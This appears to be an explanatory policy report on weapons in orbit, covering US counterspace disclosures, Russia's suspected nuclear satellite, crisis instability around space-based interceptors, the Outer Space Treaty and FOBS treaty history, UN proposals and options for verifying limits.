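On 14 September 2026 the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said that the US Space Force "now has on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend American forces against hostile action. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) calls this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement so far that it operates offensive weapons in space. Meink said afterwards that the disclosure was deliberate and the wording "very well thought out".

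"Space control" is the usual American term for protecting one's own satellites and interfering with an enemy's, so Meink was talking about counterspace weapons. It is not clear from the phrase whether these weapons jam, dazzle, grab or ram satellites. Nor is the phrase evidence that the United States has put weapons in orbit to strike the ground or stop missiles.

The disclosure may deter attacks on American satellites, but it also makes it harder for Washington to complain about rivals' weapons in orbit. China and Russia now know that some American satellites are weapons, but they have to guess which ones.

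### Russia's suspected nuclear weapon

A nuclear explosion is the only method in the table that could disable a large constellation all at once, which may be why Russia is interested in it. US officials have said since 2024 that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device. They have linked the project to Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusually high orbit, about 2,000 km up, where radiation is heavy. Russia says the satellite is for testing electronics, and US officials do not think it carries a warhead.

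The DIA testified that the project was continuing in 2026, and in November Zakharova denied new reports of a planned launch. No public evidence shows that Russia has put the device in orbit.

Lair and colleagues describe two kinds of damage from the explosion. It would immediately harm satellites in its direct line of sight, and it would fill the Earth's radiation belts with charged particles that would slowly ruin the electronics of satellites passing through them later.

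For a large constellation, the radiation belts created by a nuclear explosion in space matter more than the initial flash. If the explosion were 500 km up, the Earth and its atmosphere would block the flash from reaching about eight-ninths of the satellites spread around the planet at that height. But the satellites would keep passing through the belts. Shielding and tougher electronics would help, but would make each interceptor heavier and more expensive.

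The particles would damage Russian and Chinese satellites as well as American ones, and could endanger the crew of China's space station. Russia might accept its own losses in a desperate war, because the United States and its companies have so many more satellites. In peacetime, such an attack would enrage nearly everyone, including China.

A nuclear weapon exploded in space could also cause damage on the ground. The electromagnetic pulse from Starfish Prime put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, and a similar explosion over a modern country might damage its power grid. A government that saw a satellite carrying such a weapon overhead would therefore have some reason to worry about its territory as well as its spacecraft.

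### Why exposed weapons invite an early attack

Suppose that in a serious crisis China believes the United States might strike first and use its interceptors to shoot down any Chinese missiles that survive and are launched in retaliation. Those missiles would be more likely to get through if China first destroyed enough interceptors to open a gap in the constellation. But the American strike might destroy the radars and anti-satellite missiles China needs to do this. China would therefore have an incentive to attack the interceptors early, before it knows whether the American strike is coming.

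The United States might see the same attack as the start of a nuclear war, because a country about to launch a nuclear first strike would also begin by attacking the interceptors. American leaders would have to decide within minutes whether the attacker was preparing such a strike or was a frightened government protecting its deterrent.

Strike weapons in orbit create a similar pressure on their owner to use them early. If a general expects to lose half of them on the first day, waiting means having fewer to use.

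Leaders may also find it easy to order an attack on satellites, because it kills nobody directly and, in the case of jamming, can be temporary. But an enemy that depends on those satellites to detect nuclear missiles might take the attack far more seriously than the leaders intended.

Advocates of large constellations reply that nobody could disable thousands of small satellites quickly. To destroy half of CBO's 7,800 interceptors one at a time, a rival would need at least 3,900 successful shots, and no country is known to have nearly that many anti-satellite missiles. The owner could also launch replacements. Lair and colleagues partly agree. They expect that losing some interceptors would thin the constellation's coverage in places rather than open large gaps, because the satellites would be in different orbits.

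Large numbers protect a constellation of communications satellites, where losing 30 out of 10,000 hardly matters. They protect interceptors less, because an attacker only has to disable those that will be in range when its missiles rise, about 20 in CBO's constellation. If an anti-satellite missile cost as much as an SM-3, 20 successful shots would cost $600 million and open a gap in a $743 billion system for a few minutes. Other interceptors would soon move in, but missiles launched together could get through before then.

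The defender would see the anti-satellite missiles coming and could shoot at them, though each interceptor used this way would leave one fewer for the nuclear missiles. It could also keep spare interceptors in orbit. Both responses would be expensive compared with the attack. A 1990 study from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched missiles would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Lair and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite missiles China and Russia have actually built are probably much more expensive than the ones in that study.

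A rival could deplete the constellation without attacking it. Lair and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets whose exhaust looks like a DF-31 missile's. An automated defence with a 15-second delay might waste interceptors on them, and each mistake would be an American attack on a Chinese rocket in peacetime. An attacker could also launch some missiles from silos to draw the nearest interceptors, then fire mobile missiles through the resulting gap.

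Other countermeasures are fairly harmless to stability. A country can build missiles that burn faster, or it can give each warhead its own small rocket so that one hit no longer destroys the whole load. Russia tested the second approach in 2017. Neither requires shooting first, and a government that trusts these measures has less reason to attack satellites in a crisis.

Large numbers protect conventional strike weapons better than they protect interceptors, because a strike can often wait. If the owner had 370 weapons and a rival destroyed the 20 nearest to a bridge, others would come within reach over the following hours, and the bridge would still be there. But the owner would lose the sudden first salvo, and speed was the main reason for putting the weapons in orbit.

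## What treaties forbid and what could be verified

The main limit on orbital bombardment weapons today is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia, China and Germany have all joined. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows most other orbital bombardment weapons.

### What Article IV covers

Governments promise in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty not to "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to install such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or to station them in space in any other way (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Outer Space Treaty*).

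The Outer Space Treaty bans putting objects "carrying" weapons of mass destruction in orbit, so a state can test a rocket designed to put a bomb in orbit without breaking the treaty, as long as no bomb is on board. A ballistic missile may also carry a warhead through space on its way to a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty doesn't define "weapons of mass destruction", but governments commonly take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

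| Weapon | Does Article IV allow it in orbit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb kept in orbit | No | Article IV bans it directly |
| Nuclear FOBS | Disputed, though a country may keep it in a silo or test it without a warhead | Lawyers disagree about whether part of a circuit counts as "in orbit" |
| Kinetic rod | Yes | It is not a weapon of mass destruction |
| Conventional capsule, such as PODS | Yes | The same |

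A kinetic rod probably doesn't meet the definition of a weapon of mass destruction that a UN commission adopted in 1948, which includes future weapons as destructive as an atomic bomb. It would take more than 1,600 of the big tungsten rods to match the Hiroshima bomb's yield of 15,000 tonnes of TNT.

*U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (West, 2026) gives the usual view that international law contains no general ban on conventional weapons in space. Some analysts think the treaty bans every kind of weapon there because it repeatedly refers to peaceful purposes, but governments have not generally accepted this. The use of weapons in space is still restricted, because Article III requires countries to follow international law there, including the UN Charter. An attack that would be illegal from a bomber would therefore also be illegal from orbit.

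### Why Washington accepted the Soviet tests

The treaty had been in force for less than a month when the United States disclosed the Soviet FOBS tests. A reporter asked whether the Soviet Union had agreed not to use weapons in space. McNamara (1967), in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, replied that it had agreed only not to put warheads in "full orbit", and that FOBS used a fractional orbit. He said that letting the weapon circle the Earth several times would break the agreement and bring no military advantage.

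*Orbital Bomb Rationalizing Jolts Officials* (Marder, 1967) reported that the State Department, which is responsible for interpreting the treaty, did not know about the press conference until it was over. Several diplomats were surprised that McNamara's answer conceded a point they thought Moscow should have had to prove. Senator Henry Jackson accused the Soviet Union of a "good-faith violation" because he thought the treaty was meant to keep such "terror weapons" out of space.

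Edward Welsh, who ran the council that advised the president on space, made a more precise objection in a memo the next day. He pointed out that Article IV doesn't mention a "full orbit", and argued that a spacecraft is in orbit once it is high and fast enough to go all the way round, even if its owner brings it down early. He was right about the physics, because a FOBS warhead would keep circling if its braking rocket failed to fire. On McNamara's reading, the legality of a launch could therefore depend on whether that rocket fired.

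Welsh still thought the tests were legal if the rockets carried no warheads. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser on arms control, agreed, and considered this the main reason the Soviet Union had not broken the treaty. He also thought Article IV did not cover FOBS even in wartime. In his account, the negotiators wanted to stop countries from stationing nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime as a means of terror or blackmail. A FOBS would stay on the ground until a war began, much like an ICBM.

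Keeny probably explained better what the negotiators wanted, though Welsh's interpretation probably fits the wording they chose more closely. Specialists told Marder that a third world war might already be under way by the time a FOBS carried a real warhead, so the disagreement may have had little practical importance.

The administration also had political reasons to respond mildly. Many specialists thought it wanted to avoid a quarrel over something it probably could not prove, especially while it hoped for talks with Moscow on limiting missiles. Keeny worried that vague accusations would weaken a new treaty.

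Officials could consider FOBS dangerous and still think it legal. Ginsburgh warned in a White House memo, *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (1967), that the weapon might make the Soviet Union more willing to strike first. But on 10 November the State Department told its embassies that even a test with a live warhead would not violate the Outer Space Treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The department added that the treaty would not stop the United States from building its own FOBS.

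McNamara had implied that it would be a violation for the Soviet rocket to fly several orbits, which it could clearly do. Keeny saw that this created a problem, because he didn't think officials had worked out what they would do if the Soviet Union tested the rocket that way and they had no evidence that it carried a warhead.

China's 2021 flight raised nearly the same problem, because the vehicle went roughly all the way around the Earth. If it had carried a nuclear warhead, the flight might have been illegal even under McNamara's argument. No public evidence suggests that it carried one, so the test appears to have been lawful.

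The American position of 1967 has lasted. When the State Department condemned Russia's newer missiles, it accused Russia of breaking a treaty on intermediate-range missiles but not the Outer Space Treaty. An article in The Space Review, an online magazine, suggests that the 1967 decision partly explains why it left out the Outer Space Treaty. People now usually assume that Article IV bans all nuclear weapons from space, according to a 2022 analysis in the same magazine. That is a much stricter reading than the one the US government gave its embassies.

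### The FOBS ban that lapsed

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote a much clearer rule into the SALT II treaty of 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, bans both sides from developing, testing or deploying systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". This avoided both arguments of 1967, because nobody had to prove that a test rocket carried a warhead or decide how much of a circuit counted as an orbit.

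Under the treaty, the Soviet Union would also dismantle 12 of its 18 existing launchers at Baikonur within eight months and could convert the other six to test other missiles. Each side would use its own satellites and radars to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide what was being monitored.

SALT II never legally took effect because the United States declined to ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would observe it. The United States withdrew that promise in 1986, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985.

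The two countries renewed the ban in the START I treaty of 1991, which covers systems for placing nuclear weapons into "Earth orbit or a fraction of an Earth orbit" (FAS, *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Another clause prohibited using space launch sites for test flights of long-range missiles with re-entry vehicles, which made it harder to pass off a weapons test as a satellite launch.

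START I, which banned FOBS, expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not repeat the ban, so Russia and the United States have been free to build FOBS since 2009. New START was the last agreed limit on the size of their strategic forces, and it expired in February 2026. China never joined any of these treaties.

The remaining agreements are fairly limited. The Outer Space Treaty still applies to all three countries. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in space, but China has not joined it. In a 1988 agreement, Moscow and Washington promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

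### Proposals at the United Nations

Preventing an arms race in space has been on the UN's disarmament agenda since the early 1980s. West notes that governments have agreed on very little in that time.

Russia and China proposed a treaty in 2008 and revised it in 2014. It would ban placing any weapon in space, including conventional ones, and would count a weapon as "placed" even if it followed only part of an orbit. That would rule out kinetic rods, PODS and Golden Dome's interceptors. It would also rule out FOBS, although both sponsors have since shown an interest in sending weapons on partial orbits. China denies that its 2021 flight was a weapons test.

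The United States objected that the draft included no way to verify compliance. It also pointed out that countries could still build and store anti-satellite missiles on the ground, as Russia and China have done. Both objections are sound, but the United States also has its own reason to dislike the proposal, because it wants interceptors in orbit and now says it has weapons there.

In 2024, the United States responded to Russia's suspected nuclear satellite with a different proposal, a Security Council resolution drafted with Japan. It reaffirmed Article IV and called on countries not to develop nuclear weapons meant for orbit. This went beyond the Outer Space Treaty, which doesn't prohibit development. On 24 April, 13 of the council's 15 members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

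Russia argued that the resolution should cover every kind of weapon in space. Its amendment, which China supported, received seven votes, two fewer than it needed. Each side's proposals would have restricted mainly the other side's plans, which helps explain why neither side has succeeded.

Talks on preventing an arms race in space continue in a UN working group that the General Assembly set up to run from 2025 to 2028. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. West thinks governments now have to manage the weapons already in orbit while trying to prevent many more.

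### Could rules on autonomous weapons apply in orbit?

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

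Rules on autonomous weapons could cover some weapons in orbit, because the Geneva talks have usually described an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target without human intervention, regardless of where it is based. A rule on that basis could cover a capsule whose munition searches for its own target, or software that picks out trucks for an orbital strike. It would not cover a rod that an officer aims at a known building.

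The talks fall under a convention on conventional weapons, so a nuclear FOBS would probably be outside their scope. Even a strong agreement would allow a country to keep thousands of weapons in orbit, as long as people chose the targets. Governments may also ask for an exception for missile defence, where an interceptor can have only seconds to respond.

### What outsiders can and cannot observe

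A series of test flights is hard to hide. The American *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (Office of the Historian) judged in 1963 that tests of an orbital bombardment system should be visible at least a year or two before the weapon was accurate and reliable. This proved correct, since the Soviet Union first tested such a system in 1965 and put its first regiment on alert in 1969.

Interpreting the tests was harder. According to Time's *The Space Bomb*, American experts had tracked eleven launches since September 1966 in which the Soviet Union tried to bring a payload down within one orbit. After 14 months of analysis, McNamara thought a weapon was the likelier explanation but could not rule out tests of returning spacecraft. Outsiders had the same difficulty interpreting what China tested in 2021.

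Sensors can be less reliable for verifying a test ban than for warning of an attack. In 1967 a new American radar system detected 13 of 18 night launches of a Soviet missile as they happened. Ginsburgh thought this was too low, because "high" confidence in nuclear planning usually meant more than 97 percent. But if a country made five secret tests, each with the same five-in-18 chance of escaping detection, the chance that all five would escape would be about one in 600. Modern warning satellites do much better than that radar did.

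Outsiders can also track objects in orbit. Preston and colleagues list stable, observable and predictable orbits among the weaknesses of space weapons. But they suggest that the equipment for bringing conventional weapons down might resemble the capsules that returned film and biological specimens from orbit in the 1960s, so tracking alone might not reveal a weapon.

In March 1967, before the treaty took effect, America's top military officer, General Earle Wheeler, told senators that the United States had to develop ways to detect and verify nuclear weapons in orbit "with or without a treaty", according to *The Orbital Bombing System*. Nearly sixty years later, Wright and Fetter say that inspectors still have no technical means of doing so.

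Nuclear warheads in orbit are hard to detect, in large part because the radiation they give off weakens with the square of the distance. A detector that could just find a warhead from 50 metres away would receive a ten-thousandth as much radiation at 5 km. An inspection satellite would therefore have to approach each suspicious object very closely and match its orbit, which uses a lot of fuel and could look like an attack. Even then, it could not detect conventional warheads this way, because they give off no such radiation.

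Software is even harder to check. Two identical capsules could carry different programs, one that requires an officer to choose the target and one that selects targets automatically. The owner could replace either program by radio after an inspection. Outsiders watching an exercise might see the weapons respond quickly, but that would not prove that the software had selected the targets, because an officer could have approved them in advance.

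### Three possible limits

These differences matter for three measures that governments could consider.

| Measure | What it would limit | What other countries could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on keeping re-entry weapons in orbit | Rods, capsules and large conventional arsenals | Practice strikes, large constellations and regular disposals | A few weapons could pass as cargo capsules |
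| Ban on FOBS tests | New weapons that need flight testing | Launches, flight paths and fast descents | Spaceplane flights provide some of the same experience |
| Launch notification with inspection | Weapons disguised as satellites | Whether a rocket follows its announced path, and what is inside it | Owners of secret satellites would resist |

A ban on weapons in orbit would do the most to reassure the countries they pass over, and it would stop a conventional arms race before anyone had bought many weapons. It would work better against a large arsenal than a small one, because a country hiding 370 weapons would have to disguise several rocket loads and more than one disposal a week. A single capsule could look like any other cargo flight.

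A test ban would be easier to verify, especially if governments based it on speed. Civilian capsules land under parachutes and spaceplanes on runways, while a warhead has to stay above about 2 km/s almost to the ground to get past short-range defences. A treaty could therefore prohibit any object returning from orbit from approaching the ground faster than, say, 1 km/s. Nobody would have to prove that the object was nuclear-capable or argue about whether it had completed a full orbit.

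Such a rule would have gaps. Other countries would need sensors that could track the end of a descent deep inside China or Russia. A weapon like PODS, whose capsule might slow down before releasing a munition, could comply with the rule. And a desperate government might use a FOBS it had never tested at full speed, though it would have much less reason to trust the weapon.

Launch notification is the cheapest measure and the easiest to start with. An attacker could announce a false flight path, but radar operators could see within minutes that the rocket was not following it. The notification also has to reach the radar crews, and in 1995 Norway's notice of a rocket launch did not reach Russia's crews.

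Inspections before launch would reveal more, since inspectors could examine payloads up close. Suppose a country launches 100 rockets a year, slightly more than China did in 2025, and inspectors check the payloads of 20 chosen at random. If eight of the 100 carry weapons, the inspectors have an 84 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 36 percent if two carry weapons and 20 percent if only one does. Random inspections would therefore probably expose a large arsenal, but they could easily miss the one or two rockets that might be enough for a decapitation strike. To guard against such a strike, inspectors would have to check nearly every launch, including those of spy satellites.

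### Would limits bind only the compliant?

Critics of arms control worry that a law-abiding country would give up its weapons while a rival hid some. *A Roadmap for Assessing Space Weapons* (Gleason and Hays, 2020) makes the related argument that the United States can no longer hope its own restraint will encourage China and Russia to hold back, as it could around 2002, when Americans last had a serious public debate about weapons in space. The paper's reason is that both countries have since tested anti-satellite weapons and can station weapons in orbit. It also cites a 2013 Chinese military text that lists attacks on ground, sea and air targets among the missions of forces in space.

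They want the United States to compare such weapons with the alternatives rather than simply deploy them. They warn that fast, accurate strikes from orbit could threaten a country's nuclear deterrent, and that this risk might outweigh every other consideration.

Cheating is most worrying when countries make promises about payloads and software, which nobody can check well. It is less worrying for tests, because a country that broke a test ban would probably be seen doing it. A country also loses little by forgoing a weapon that would add little to its existing forces. The United States had decided against FOBS for that reason, and McNamara kept to the decision after the Soviet tests.

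The Soviet Union gave up its FOBS under a treaty that neither side had ratified, so an agreement without legal force can sometimes work. But by then the Soviet Union had little use for the weapon, and Golden Dome gives China more reason to want FOBS now. Beijing would probably ask for limits on American interceptors in return for giving up FOBS, and the United States is unlikely to agree while it pursues a plan that might put thousands of interceptors in orbit.
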